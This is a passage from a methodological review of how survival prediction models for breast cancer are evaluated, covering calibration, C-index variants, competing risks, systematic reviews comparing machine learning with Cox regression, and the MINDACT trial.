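| Doubled | 8%, 16%, 40% | 0.66 | 400 | 44 | 0.004 |
| Cruder | 5.3%, 5.3%, 20% | 0.60 | 100 | 20 | 0.011 |

Doubling the predictions keeps the women in the same order, so the AUROC and the C-index don't change. But the 300 women at 8% now have a prediction of 16%, which is above the 10% threshold, so their doctors would treat them. Of these women, 24 would relapse and 276 would not. At this threshold, nine unnecessary treatments count as much as one necessary one, so the harm of treating the 276 outweighs the benefit of treating the 24. Net benefit falls from 0.020 − 0.080 × (0.1/0.9) = 0.011 to 0.044 − 0.356 × (0.1/0.9) = 0.004. A reader who compared only AUROCs would prefer the doubled model to the cruder one, even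 though patients would be better off with the cruder one.

The harm depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 18%, the doubled model flags the same 100 women as the accurate one and does no harm, though its ICI is still 0.068. Predictions that are too low can be just as harmful. At a threshold of 10%, a model that predicted a third of each woman's true risk would flag nobody, for a net benefit of 0.

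Lundgren and colleagues compared two versions of PREDICT in young Swedish women. The two ranked the women equally well, but one version's average error at ten years was about twice the other's.

Recalibration can correct the doubled model. The model predicts 136 recurrences where 68 occur, so a researcher with local data might halve its baseline hazard. A prediction of 8% then becomes 1 − 0.92^0.5, or 4.1%, while 16% becomes 8.3% and 40% becomes 22.5%. The 22.5% is still slightly too high, but all 1,000 women return to the correct side of the threshold, and net benefit returns to 0.011. The women's ranking does not change, because the same increasing formula is applied to every prediction.

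For the same reason, recalibration cannot help the cruder model separate women at 4% risk from women at 8%. A single correction also cannot fix errors that run in opposite directions. In the Dutch registry, PREDICT overestimated mortality among women aged 40 or under and underestimated it among women over 70, so lowering everyone's predicted risk would improve the predictions for the younger women but worsen them for the older women.

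### The C-index and risk at a fixed year

Even as a measure of ranking, the C-index has a weakness when the prediction concerns a fixed year. In *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks*, Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2019) require at minimum that no model can score higher than the true risks, and they call a measure that meets this requirement proper. They prove that the AUROC at a fixed time is proper and that the C-index is not.

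A five-year risk is the probability that a woman relapses by year five, but the C-index also depends on how well a model predicts who relapses first. For example, a study might follow 100 women with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. In each group 20 women relapse within five years, all in year one in the fast-growing group and all in year four in the slow-growing group. Everyone's true five-year risk is 20%. A model that correctly gives everyone a 20% risk has a C-index of 0.5, because all its predictions are tied.

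A wrong model predicts a risk of 30% for the fast group and 10% for the slow group. It correctly orders the 2,000 pairs in which a woman from the fast group relapses first. It wrongly orders the 1,600 pairs in which a woman from the slow group relapses and one from the fast group stays well. The other 3,200 pairs are within a group, so their predictions tie and each pair counts as half. The model's C-index is (2,000 + 3,200/2)/6,800 = 0.53, which is higher than the C-index of the true risks. The five-year AUROC is 0.5 for both.

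The gap is small here because the wrong model gains only from the 400 pairs in which both women relapse. The gap grows as events become more common. In Blanche and colleagues' example, 63% of patients have the event within a year at every value of a marker, but the marker affects when in the year it happens. The true one-year risks have a C-index of 0.50, while a Cox model based on the marker has a C-index of 0.619.

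Blanche and colleagues also show that no model can have a higher C-index than the true risks if the patients with the higher hazard at the start still have the higher hazard at every later time, as the Cox model assumes. Breast cancer does not reliably meet this condition. ER-negative cancers tend to return early and ER-positive ones late, which is why PREDICT has separate models for them.

The two measures can also give quite different values for the same predictions. Blanche and colleagues fitted a Cox model with eight variables to the data on German women with affected nodes. Its five-year AUROC was 0.754, and its C-index over the same five years, reweighted for censoring, was 0.682. Comparing a new model's AUROC with an old model's published C-index could therefore show a gain of about 0.07 even if the new model predicted no better.

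In kidney cancer patients, a published nomogram had a C-index of 0.822 by the original formula and 0.672 by the reweighted one when all 17 years of follow-up were included. When the calculation was limited to five years, the two values were within 0.02 of each other. Reweighting gives great influence to the few patients who have an event late in a study, after most others have been censored, so a C-index without a stated time limit can be very unstable.

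### Choosing among the C-indices

A Cox model gives each patient one number, which fixes her rank. Many forest and neural-network models instead predict a whole survival curve for each patient, and two patients' curves may cross. When they do, researchers have to decide which patient is at higher risk before they can calculate a C-index.

*Avoiding C-hacking when evaluating survival distribution predictions with discrimination measures* (Sonabend, Bender and Vollmer, 2021) lists the usual ways to calculate a C-index from predicted survival distributions. Researchers can compare patients' predicted risks at one fixed time, their mean or median predicted survival times, or their expected mortality, which is the sum of a patient's predicted cumulative hazard over all time points. They can also use Antolini's C-index, which compares two patients' predicted survival probabilities at the time the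 first of them has the event. "C-hacking" means choosing the version that favours one's own model, whether deliberately or not.

Their demonstration used a small dataset on laboratory rats, with one random split into training and test animals. They trained a Cox model, a random survival forest and a boosting model, and then showed four ways to report the results:

- The Cox model beats the forest by Antolini's C-index, 0.852 to 0.757.
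- The forest beats the Cox model by expected mortality, 0.878 to 0.859.
- The Cox model beats boosting by the reweighted C-index, 0.861 to 0.853.
- The forest comes first with 0.897, followed by the Cox model with 0.861 and boosting with 0.853.

The last report is the most misleading because its figure for the forest comes from the fixed time at which the forest did best, while the other two figures come from a different version of the C-index. In a paper, all three might appear in one column headed "C-index".

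Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *The C-index Multiverse*, found the same problem in breast cancer data. They trained five models on data from 1,937 METABRIC patients, of whom 1,125 died. Their results for each model include Antolini's C-index and a version that ranks patients by average predicted survival time, counts only deaths within ten years and reweights for censoring.

| Model | Ten-year C-index | Antolini's C-index |
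|---|---|---|
| Cox | 0.635 | 0.632 |
| DeepSurv | 0.640 | 0.634 |
| Cox-Time | 0.641 | 0.649 |
| Random survival forest | 0.640 | 0.659 |
| DeepHit | 0.591 | 0.660 |

DeepHit is the best model by Antolini's C-index and clearly the worst by the other version. Part of its training loss rewards correct ordering of pairs of patients at the time of the first event, which is almost what Antolini's C-index measures. Its predicted survival curves also lay close together, which Sierra and colleagues read as a sign of poor calibration. Scores for the Cox model and DeepSurv barely differ between the two versions because both models assume proportional hazards, so their predicted curves never cross.

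The result also varies with the software, because programs differ in how they treat tied predictions and tied event times, whether they reweight for censoring, and whether they set a time limit by default. One Python package reports C or 1 − C, whichever is larger, so a model that ranked patients backwards would appear to rank them well. Ties made almost no difference in METABRIC, but they matter more when a model's only inputs are a few categories.

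Researchers disagree on the best way to turn a predicted survival curve into a rank. Sonabend and colleagues recommend expected mortality. Sierra and colleagues found it unstable because it depends on the logarithm of predicted survival, which falls without limit as survival approaches zero. They prefer the average survival time within a fixed period, such as ten years. Their advice seems better suited to breast cancer, where a clinically sensible period is easy to choose in advance.

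### When hazards are not proportional

Some models that lose under one C-index may have been scored unfairly. *Beyond Cox Models* (Rossi, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have underestimated machine learning by scoring it with the original C-index, which assumes one fixed ranking of patients. Rossi and colleagues tested eight methods on three simulated and three real datasets. In the simulation with strongly non-proportional hazards, Cox models had a C-index of 0.66. SurvTRACE, a deep-learning model, reached 0.90 by Antolini's C-index, about 0.1 ahead of a boosting model that assumes proportional hazards. That lead disappeared with the original C-index, averaged over three fixed times.

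The same thing happened on a smaller scale in METABRIC, where methods without the proportional-hazards assumption scored higher only on Antolini's C-index. In the combined Rotterdam and German data, nearly all methods performed equally well. Rossi and colleagues had also chosen each model's settings by Antolini's C-index, which helps models that can exploit it.

Antolini's version also has a flaw. Gandy and Matcham (2022), in *A Proper Concordance Index for Time-Varying Risk*, simulated 2,000 people in two groups. The first group had a constant hazard of 0.5. The second group's hazard started at 0 and rose steadily, passing 0.5 at time 0.5. After that, members of the second group were more likely to have the next event, but their probability of having survived so far stayed higher until time 1 because their early risk had been so low. Antolini's C-index compares these survival probabilities,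 so between times 0.5 and 1 it counts the true model's ranking as wrong.

A false model that halved the first group's hazard made the survival curves cross earlier, at time 0.5, where the hazards cross. This raised its average Antolini score to 0.57, compared with 0.53 for the true model. In 100 simulated datasets, the true model never had the highest Antolini score. Gandy and Matcham prove that comparing the two patients' hazards at the time of the first event avoids this error. With that version, the true model ranked first or tied for first in 98 datasets. It tied with a model whose hazard for the second group was ten times too high after time 0.5, because even a proper C-index depends only on order. Gandy and Matcham built the example to show that such errors are possible, and they say further studies would have to establish how typical they are.

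Much of this argument can be avoided when the decision is about chemotherapy, because a doctor who needs a ten-year risk doesn't need to know which of two patients will relapse first. The AUROC at ten years measures how well a model ranks patients who relapse within ten years above those who don't, whether or not hazards are proportional. A calibration curve at ten years shows whether the predicted percentages are right.

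### The dispute over the C-index

Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025) make the broadest case against current practice in *Position*, whose full title includes the phrase "stop chasing the C-index". They reviewed 92 survival papers published between 2023 and 2025 and judged that about 72% used scores that did not fit the paper's stated aim, often without giving their assumptions about censoring. One paper set out to predict when leukaemia patients would have an event but reported only a C-index, which would be the same whether every predicted time was correct or twice as long as the true one.

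They also ran a simulation in which patients' chance of leaving the study early depended on their risk, as might happen when very ill women stop attending. They trained a Cox model on these data and scored it against the true event times, which are known in a simulation. As the link between risk and dropout grew stronger, the model's ranking of patients hardly changed, with the C-index falling from 0.634 to 0.609. Its predicted probabilities became much worse, and the integrated Brier score, for which lower is better, rose from 0.090 to 0.245. Without the true event times, the usual scores were biased and could even make the model appear to have improved.

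No recent paper seems to be devoted to defending the C-index, but Lillelund and colleagues set out the main arguments for it. It can be used to compare how well models rank patients, even if the baseline hazard is wrong or the event rates don't match. Gains in the C-index often accompany gains in other scores. Any bias from censoring may also be equal for two models tested on the same patients. They answer these arguments by noting that good ranking does not guarantee accurate probabilities, and that the bias need not be equal when two models handle censoring differently.

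Some evidence supports the second argument. Across their datasets and methods, Rossi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between Antolini's C-index and the Brier score, or 0.92 without DeepHit. Part of this correlation may exist only because some datasets were easier than others, and in METABRIC the methods had nearly the same Brier scores. In *The C-index illusion*, da Silva and Alvares (2026) rebuilt three published models of hard-drive failure, loan default and users leaving a website. They tested directly for ranking inversion, in which the C-index would favour a different model from the other scores, and found no significant evidence of it. But they did find calibration errors in the hard-drive model, even though its published C-index was 0.958.

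The proposed replacements have drawbacks too. The ordinary C-index gives a pair of women with predicted risks of 10% and 11% the same weight as a pair with risks of 5% and 50%. *Smooth Concordance Metrics for Survival Models* (2026) describes how the chance of a correct ranking changes with the difference in predicted risk. This measure depends on a statistical model of that relationship, which the ordinary C-index doesn't need. Lillelund and colleagues themselves rank the original C-index second of seven scores for ease of interpretation.

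The C-index is a reasonable score for how well a model ranks patients by risk, and ranking is all that anyone can measure for a test such as ICM+, which gives a risk score but no percentage. A higher C-index does not show that a model would improve decisions at a treatment threshold. On the evidence so far, it usually indicates a better model, but it is occasionally misleading, mostly for models trained directly to rank patients.

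### Four outcomes with similar names

Changing the outcome can alter a result more than changing the score. The STEEP criteria, first published in 2007, define standard outcomes for trials of breast cancer treatment after surgery. The table shows which events count in three of these outcomes and in breast cancer-specific survival, which registry studies often use.

| Event | Overall survival | Breast cancer-specific survival | Invasive disease-free survival | Distant recurrence-free survival |
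|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from breast cancer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Death from another cause | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Distant recurrence | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Invasive recurrence in the same breast or nearby | No | No | Yes | No |
| New invasive cancer in the other breast | No | No | Yes | No |
| New invasive cancer elsewhere in the body | No | No | Yes | No |

Distant recurrence-free survival is easy to misread because, under the STEEP definition, it counts a fatal heart attack as an event. The Recurrence Score, RSClin and CTS5 all estimate the risk of distant recurrence, which does not include such deaths. Invasive disease-free survival also counts a new bowel cancer, which the features of a breast tumour can hardly predict. Such events lower the C-index of a test that measures only the tumour, but they may raise the C-index of a model that includes age, since older women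 have more of them.

### Deaths from other causes

An older woman might have an 8% risk of dying from breast cancer within ten years and a 25% risk of dying from something else first. Her ten-year risk of death from any cause is therefore 33%.

If a researcher treats the other deaths as censored, the Kaplan–Meier method gives a third figure. The accumulated hazard of death from any cause is −ln(0.67) = 0.400. With constant hazards, breast cancer accounts for 8/33 of it, or 0.097, and 1 − exp(−0.097) is about 9.3%. That is the risk she would face if nothing else could kill her and her hazard of breast cancer death stayed the same. The Aalen–Johansen method, which counts women who have died of other causes as no longer able to die of breast cancer, gives 8%. As da Silva and Alvares note, the Kaplan–Meier figure is always at least as high.

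A perfectly accurate model that predicts 8% would seem to underestimate her risk if the study compared it with 9.3%. In the English cohort, Clift and colleagues censored other deaths only in their Cox model, which may partly explain why that model slightly overestimated risk. For a younger woman with an 8% risk of breast cancer death and a 1% risk of other death, the same calculation gives 8.04%, so the method hardly matters. Data from Lundgren and colleagues support this. Of the 726 young women in their ten-year analysis, 94 died of breast cancer and 12 of other causes, and PREDICT version 2.2 had almost the same ICI for breast cancer death (0.097) as for any death (0.098).

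The choice between 8% and 33% matters far more, because chemotherapy prevents breast cancer deaths but not heart attacks. If chemotherapy multiplies the hazard of breast cancer death by 0.78, as PREDICT assumes, it lowers the older woman's risk of breast cancer death from 8% to about 6.3%, a gain of less than 2 percentage points. Someone who wrongly applied the same reduction to her risk of death from any cause would calculate a drop from 33% to about 27%, an apparent gain of 6 points. Under the rule used at the Cambridge Breast Unit, doctors would usually advise against chemotherapy for a gain of less than 2 points and recommend it for a gain of 6.

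Competing risks also complicate the C-index. Suppose one woman dies of a stroke in year three and another dies of breast cancer in year eight. If the stroke counts as censoring, we can't tell which woman would have died of breast cancer first, so the C-index excludes the pair. If it counts as a competing event, the first woman can never die of breast cancer, so the second should have the higher predicted risk. According to *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026), the known problems of the C-index, including C-hacking, also apply when there are competing risks.

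### Tools scored on the wrong outcome or period

An excellent tool can look useless if it is tested on an outcome it wasn't designed to predict. Imagine a study of 500 women aged 50 and 500 women aged 75. Over ten years, each younger woman has a 12% risk of dying from breast cancer and a 2% risk of dying from something else. Each older woman has an 8% risk of dying from breast cancer and a 25% risk of dying from something else. A tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer death exactly gives the younger women 12% and the older women 8%. If the study counts deaths from any cause, the tool ranks the two groups in the wrong order, because the total risk is 14% for the younger women and 33% for the older women.

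| | Scored on breast cancer death | Scored on any death |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths predicted by the tool | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths that occur | 100 | 235 |
| AUROC of the tool | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| AUROC of ranking by age alone | 0.44 | 0.63 |

When the study counts deaths from any cause, the perfect tool ranks the women worse than chance, and age alone ranks them better than the tool does. Recalibration could correct the predicted total number of deaths but not the ranking. A machine-learning model trained on deaths from any cause would learn to give older women higher risks. It would easily outperform the tool without using any information about tumours, but it would be a poor guide to decisions about chemotherapy.

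PREDICT is less prone to this error than most tools because it estimates breast cancer deaths and other deaths separately, and researchers can add the two. They still have to use the estimate that matches the outcome they count, and may not have done so in the comparison on MA.27 data.

The prediction period also matters. If a woman's ten-year risk is 10% and her hazard is constant, her five-year risk is about 5%. Comparing ten-year predictions with five-year outcomes would therefore make the tool appear to overestimate risk twofold. A researcher can convert the percentages using the baseline hazard, but can't convert the ranking of patients, because different features predict early and late recurrence. The starting point matters too, because a study that tested CTS5 from diagnosis onwards would count early recurrences, which CTS5 is not designed to predict.

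### The test of an Oncotype nomogram on SEER data

*External validation of the Oncotype DX breast cancer recurrence score nomogram* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2025) reports that a nomogram performed poorly and that a machine-learning model did better. Orucevic and colleagues had built the nomogram as a cheap substitute for the 21-gene test, using age, tumour size, grade, progesterone receptor status and tumour type to predict a woman's Recurrence Score. The direct way to validate it is to compare its predictions with laboratory-reported scores.

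Wang and colleagues used the nomogram to sort 64,459 women from the SEER registries and 345 women from a Beijing hospital into low, intermediate and high risk groups. Within each group, they compared the overall survival of women who had chemotherapy with that of women who did not. In SEER, women who had chemotherapy lived longer in all three groups. In Beijing, survival did not differ significantly in any group. Wang and colleagues concluded that the nomogram may not accurately assess the benefit of chemotherapy.

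The outcome here is mismatched, though the question behind it is fair. Doctors use the Recurrence Score to decide on chemotherapy, so they would want to know whether a substitute identifies the women who benefit. These data cannot show that, and the real Recurrence Score might well have failed the same test. Treatment was not assigned at random, and doctors tend to give chemotherapy to younger and fitter patients, who would live longer anyway. The median age in SEER was 67, so many of the deaths were probably from other causes. In TAILORx, which did randomly assign treatment to women with middle scores, those who went without chemotherapy fared about as well as those who received it.

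The follow-up was also too short. The median was 17 months in SEER and 18 months in Beijing, but all the women had ER-positive, node-negative cancer, which often returns only after many years. Chemotherapy could hardly have produced a large survival difference among low-risk women in that time, so the difference in SEER is a sign that the treated and untreated women were not comparable.

The new model, a random survival forest with the same five inputs, had a C-index for overall survival of 0.799 in SEER, which supplied its training data, and 0.793 in Beijing (confidence interval 0.687 to 0.934). Wang and colleagues give no C-index for the nomogram, so the two models were never compared on the same score. They also chose the forest from ten candidates partly by its C-index in the Beijing women, so that group is not a fully independent test. Age became more influential in the forest as follow-up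 lengthened, while the other inputs stayed about equally important, as one would expect if the model had partly learned to predict death from old age.

To show that the forest can guide chemotherapy, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison of treated and untreated women within the forest's risk groups. Survival differed significantly in the high-risk group but not in the low-risk group. But treatment was again not randomly assigned, and a low-risk group has fewer deaths, which makes any difference harder to detect. This study provides no evidence about how well the nomogram predicts the Recurrence Score.

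## What the systematic reviews found

Individual studies use different comparators, scores and outcomes, so readers often turn to systematic reviews. In a systematic review, researchers search the literature by fixed rules and assess every study that qualifies. Some reviews include a meta-analysis, which averages the studies' results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Two reviews of survival models for all types of cancer were published within a month of each other in late 2025, and their abstracts differ on whether machine learning predicts better than Cox regression.

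### Two reviews of the same question

*Comparison of machine learning methods versus traditional Cox regression for survival prediction* (Huang, Bazzazzadehgan and colleagues, 2025) found that the two approaches performed about equally. O'Donnell and colleagues reported that machine learning performed better in almost all cancer types.

| | Huang and colleagues | O'Donnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
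| Published | 28 October 2025 | 20 November 2025 |
| Studies included | 21 | 196 |
| Studies in the main comparison | 7 | 39 |
| Cox model required for inclusion | Yes | No |
| Confidence interval required | Yes, for pooling | No |
| Score | C-index or AUROC | C-index for overall survival |
| Method | Average difference | Results listed by cancer type |
| Main result | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) | Machine learning ahead in almost all types |

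The 0.01 is a standardised mean difference, which usually expresses a gap in standard deviations. Even if it were a raw difference in C-index, it would only be as large as the gap between 0.70 and 0.71.

Much of the disagreement comes from the inclusion rules. O'Donnell and colleagues accepted any study that used machine learning to estimate survival over time. Only 104 of their 196 studies also tested a traditional model, so the others could not be used to compare machine learning with Cox regression. For the main comparison, they took the 57 studies that gave a C-index for overall survival, but dropped four that did not separate cancer types and 14 that showed their results only in graphs.

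Huang and colleagues could pool only the third of their studies that reported confidence intervals, because a meta-analysis uses those intervals to weight each study. This rule may have selected the better studies, since teams that report confidence intervals may be more careful in other ways too, but it left very few. *Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication*, a review with the same rule, could pool only six studies. The average AUROC was 0.70 for machine learning and 0.62 for logistic regression, and the difference was not statistically significant. A gap of 0.08 would be important if real, and six very dissimilar studies cannot rule it out. Huang and colleagues' narrower interval is more informative because it makes a large average advantage for machine learning unlikely.

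The two reviews also covered different data. Huang and colleagues limited theirs to observational studies using real-world data, which usually means registries and hospital records. In the other review, 70 studies used gene or protein data, 40 used measurements extracted from medical scans, and 23 used raw images. An ordinary Cox model performs poorly with thousands of inputs, so a review that includes many studies with that many inputs will tend to favour machine learning.

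Search dates probably matter less, because they can hardly explain why one review has nine times as many studies as the other. O'Donnell and colleagues searched up to 24 February 2023, so they missed the large English cohort study, published that May, in which Cox regression did best.

O'Donnell and colleagues listed the C-indices for each cancer type and looked for the methods that did best, without calculating an average. For liver, ovarian and thyroid cancer and for melanoma, they listed only one study, by Ning and colleagues, with 295 to 499 patients per cancer type. Its Cox models had C-indices between 0.493 and 0.577, little or no better than guessing, while its best method scored between 0.653 and 0.862. So for four of the cancer types in which machine learning did better, the evidence is a single study with a very weak comparator.

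The reviews' findings differ less than a reader would expect from their abstracts. O'Donnell and colleagues write that their results for penalised regression, forests and boosting are consistent with earlier benchmarks, in which these methods performed about as well as Cox models. The advantage they report comes mainly from deep learning and from multi-task methods, which learn several related predictions at once.

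### Results for breast cancer and deep learning

Huang and colleagues reviewed 21 studies, eight of which used deep learning. Their main result combines different cancers and different kinds of machine learning, so it cannot settle the question for breast cancer or for deep learning. They recommend that future reviews compare specific models in specific cancers.

O'Donnell and colleagues do report results by cancer type. In breast cancer, Cox models generally did better than random survival forests, boosting did particularly well in the few studies that tried it, and deep learning usually beat Cox. Five of their breast cancer comparisons, from papers by Katzman, Jing and Chi and their colleagues, give a C-index for a Cox model, a forest and a deep network:

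| Patients | Paper | Cox | Forest | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,980 | Katzman | 0.632 | 0.620 | 0.654 |
| 1,980 | Jing | 0.631 | 0.619 | 0.661 |
| 2,232 | Katzman | 0.659 | 0.648 | 0.676 |
| 2,232 | Jing | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.688 |
| 154,401 | Chi | 0.791 | 0.801 | 0.809 |

Deep learning does better in every row of the table, by 0.017 to 0.030. But Katzman and Jing almost certainly used the same two datasets, since their patient numbers match and their Cox and forest results are nearly identical, so the table contains at most three independent comparisons. The forest did worse than Cox on the two smaller datasets and better on the largest, so the finding that Cox models generally do better than forests in breast cancer also depends partly on counting the same patients twice.

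The developers of a method may also get better results from it than other people do. Katzman and colleagues developed DeepSurv, which beat their Cox model by 0.022 on the 1,980 METABRIC patients. When Sierra and colleagues, who had developed neither model, trained both on METABRIC data, DeepSurv's lead was at most 0.005. The two teams used slightly different patients and scoring methods, which could account for some of the difference.

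O'Donnell and colleagues similarly found that, across all cancers, the method a paper introduced usually had the best result, and few other teams had tested these methods. In papers that included several deep-learning models, DeepSurv generally performed worse than the others. The reviewers suspect biased study design and publication bias, and recommend testing the new methods outside the studies that introduced them.

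### The best of many models

A newer review, *Evaluating the Performance of Machine Learning Models for Predicting 5-Year Breast Cancer* (Chalil, Therayangalath and colleagues, 2026), covers only breast cancer. It combined 15 studies that used routine clinical data to predict five-year outcomes, and found an average AUROC of 0.83 (0.80 to 0.86).

The 0.83 is too optimistic because Chalil and colleagues used only the best machine-learning model from each study, as they acknowledge. One study had tried 11 models. Suppose a team tests ten equally good models with a true AUROC of 0.80, and chance shifts each result by about 0.02. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score 0.83 on average. The errors are correlated, though, because all ten models are tested on the same patients. With a correlation of 0.75, the best model would still average more than 0.81.

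The same effect distorts any tally of winners. If nine of the ten equally good models use machine learning and one is a Cox model, a machine-learning model will come first in about nine studies out of ten. Correlated errors make the winning margin smaller but don't change these odds.

The review gives a separate average AUROC for each type of model. The average was 0.79 (0.70 to 0.85) for logistic regression, 0.82 (0.76 to 0.87) for random forests and 0.84 (0.78 to 0.89) for XGBoost. Multilayer neural networks averaged 0.88, but this came from two studies and had a wide interval (0.56 to 0.98). The averages come from different sets of studies, so the differences may reflect the patients rather than the algorithms.

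An AUROC of 0.83 does not describe a typical study well, even as a summary of the best results. The AUROCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.96, and Chalil and colleagues attribute 99.8% of the variation to real differences between the studies rather than chance. The studies counted different outcomes, including death and recurrence, and enrolled different patients, from women under 40 to women whose cancer had spread to the bones. Most of the models were yes-or-no classifiers, which typically ignore censored patients. Many studies used the SEER registries, so some women may be counted more than once, which would make the confidence interval too narrow.

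### Publication bias

Publication bias arises when studies with favourable results are more likely to be published. Suppose many teams compare Cox regression with a new model that is equally good, and chance shifts the measured difference in C-index by about 0.02. If only the teams whose new model scored higher publish, the average published lead will be 0.016, even if every team reports its own data honestly. That lead is close to the smallest deep-learning gains in the table above.

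Reviewers look for this bias by plotting each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly around the average, and a gap on the unfavourable side suggests that some results are missing. Chalil and colleagues found a lopsided plot, and Egger's test for asymmetry was significant (P < 0.001). But the asymmetry could have other causes. The studies differed greatly, and on the logarithmic scale used in this meta-analysis, an AUROC near 1 has a larger standard error than one near 0.8 from the same number of patients. High results therefore look less precise even if no study is missing.

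### The quality of the studies

*The majority of 922 prediction models supporting breast cancer* (2022), the largest quality review in this field, covers models from 534 studies published between 2010 and 2020, including conventional ones. The reviewers used PROBAST, a checklist that covers a study's participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. They judged 878 of the 922 models (95%) to be at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the methods could have distorted the reported accuracy but did not necessarily do so.

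Clift and colleagues report that only 27 models were at low risk of bias. Just one of these was meant to estimate the risk of breast cancer death in women with disease of any stage, and its developers had data on only 287 women from one health department in Spain.

Of the 922 models, 285 could not be used because the papers describing them left out part of the final model. *External validation of 87 clinical prediction models*, a follow-up study, could test only 9% of the 922 on Dutch registry data. It excluded 262 because their descriptions were incomplete and 521 because the registry lacked the necessary data.

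These problems predate the current interest in machine learning. *Prognostic models for breast cancer* (Phung, Tin Tin and Elwood, 2019) reviewed 58 models published before 2017, including 32 Cox models and six neural networks. Only 17 had been externally validated, and these were often less accurate in the new patients, especially in young, elderly and high-risk women, but the Nottingham Prognostic Index kept its predictive ability in most populations.

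Machine-learning studies have not done better. O'Donnell and colleagues counted how many of theirs carried out some basic checks:

| | Breast cancer only (22 studies) | All cancers (196 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| External validation | 2 | 39 |
| No validation of any kind | 4 | 11 |
| Calibration assessed | 5 | 49 |
| Decision curve | 0 | 6 |
| Stated when in a patient's care the model applies | 4 | 56 |

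The calibration figures are generous, because they include studies that reported only a Brier score, which mixes calibration with ranking.

O'Donnell and colleagues also found a more serious error, known as leakage. In nine studies, the researchers selected variables that were associated with survival in the whole dataset, and only then split the patients into training and test groups. The test patients' outcomes had therefore already influenced the model. With thousands of genes, some will be associated with survival by chance, and they will seem to predict it in the test group too, because the test patients' data were used to select them. Another 13 studies did not make clear when they had selected their variables.

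Ratings of bias also depend on who does the rating, so a "low risk" label in one review may not mean the same as in another. Chalil and colleagues used PROBAST too, and rated the analysis as high risk in only four of their 15 studies, although few of the 15 assessed calibration and only three used external validation.

### Do the gains shrink in better studies?

The best-known evidence is a 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues, which compared machine learning with logistic regression in many areas of medicine. According to *COVID-19 Prognostic Models*, the average AUROC of the two methods did not differ in comparisons at low risk of bias, and machine learning had a higher one only in comparisons at higher risk. Too few studies reported calibration for the reviewers to compare it.

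Later papers interpret this result in opposite ways. *COVID-19 Prognostic Models* suggests that machine learning's better performance in high-bias studies is a potential advantage of the method. *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning*, a review of cancer models, says that high-bias studies tended to favour machine learning erroneously. The second interpretation makes more sense, because an advantage that appears only in flawed comparisons probably comes from the flaws.

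The breast cancer evidence fits this pattern, though nobody seems to have repeated the 2019 analysis for breast cancer survival models. The English cohort study and the neutral benchmark on 34 datasets found no general advantage for machine learning, while the largest gains tend to come from small studies or from developers testing their own methods. However, these studies differ in their data as well as their quality. The more careful comparisons mostly used a few well-understood variables. Machine learning has the most to gain from data on genes and images, but studies of these are often smaller and more prone to leakage.

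Simulations could help separate the two explanations, because researchers know the true risks in data they generate. However, *A scoping methodological review of simulation studies comparing statistical and machine learning* found that most simulation comparisons were unfair too. Eight of the ten articles it covered simulated nonlinear effects or hazard ratios that changed over time, but none of the eight included these features in the Cox model.

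*A comprehensive simulation study evaluating the predictive performance of Cox proportional hazards* (2026) found that the Cox model predicted well in small and large samples when its formula was correct. When the formula missed nonlinear effects and the data contained many irrelevant variables, tree-based models did better than both the Cox model and DeepSurv. In the final version of their benchmark, Burk and colleagues report that some tree-based and boosting methods had a meaningful advantage on datasets with nonlinear effects, interactions or changing hazard ratios. They recommend starting with a Cox model and trying machine learning mainly when there is evidence that the Cox model does not fit.

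## Randomised trials and regulatory clearance

Even a flawless accuracy study cannot show whether patients do better when doctors act on the new estimate. A more accurate model may lead to the same treatment as the old one for nearly every woman, or it may lead more women to receive a treatment that does not help them. Researchers have to let the tool guide treatment for some patients and not for others, then compare their outcomes, as the MINDACT trial did with the 70-gene test.

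### How MINDACT compared two tools

MINDACT enrolled 6,693 women with up to three affected nodes at 112 hospitals in nine European countries between 2007 and 2011. The 70-gene test rated each woman's genomic risk as low or high, and a modified version of Adjuvant! Online did the same for her clinical risk (Piccart, van 't Veer and colleagues, 2021, *70-gene signature as an aid for treatment decisions in early breast cancer*). Clinical risk was low if a woman's estimated chance of surviving breast cancer for ten years without drug treatment was above 88% for ER-positive disease or above 92% for ER-negative disease.

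| Clinical risk | Genomic risk | Women at enrolment | Chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 2,634 | No |
| Low | High | 690 | Decided at random |
| High | Low | 1,497 | Decided at random |
| High | High | 1,872 | Yes |

When the clinical and genomic results disagreed, a computer randomly selected which one to follow. A woman with high clinical risk and low genomic risk had chemotherapy if the clinical result was selected, and no chemotherapy if the genomic result was selected.

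This directly tests a new tool against a clinical one, because the choice of tool affects treatment only for the 2,187 women with conflicting results. *The PROMISe to increase precision in adjuvant therapy for early breast cancer* mentions criticism of the design and responds that logistics, money and ethics shape a trial as well as science. Assigning every woman at random to one tool or the other would have been very inefficient. Suppose two tools disagree about a third of women, and following the better one lowers the risk of recurrence in that third from 10% to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a trial that randomises only those women needs about 6,400 of them, and has to test about 19,000 women to find them. A trial that randomises everyone needs about 58,000, because two-thirds of the women in each arm would get the same treatment with either tool.

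### What MINDACT found

The main analysis tested whether women with high clinical but low genomic risk did well enough without chemotherapy, rather than comparing the two arms. The outcome was distant metastasis-free survival, which counts distant recurrences and deaths from any cause. The researchers had decided in advance that the whole 95% confidence interval for the five-year rate had to lie above 92%. The trial met this goal in 2016, when the rate was 94.7% (92.5% to 96.2%), and the rate was 95.1% (93.1% to 96.6%) with more complete follow-up of the same 644 women.

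The random comparison in this group was a secondary analysis, and MINDACT was too small to settle it. In 2016, chemotherapy appeared to improve the five-year rate by 1.5 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. After a median of 8.7 years, Piccart and colleagues reported these eight-year rates:

| Women with high clinical and low genomic risk | With chemotherapy | Without | Difference in points | Hazard ratio |
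|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,497 | 92.0% | 89.4% | 2.6 (−0.5 to 5.7) | 0.66 (0.48 to 0.92) |
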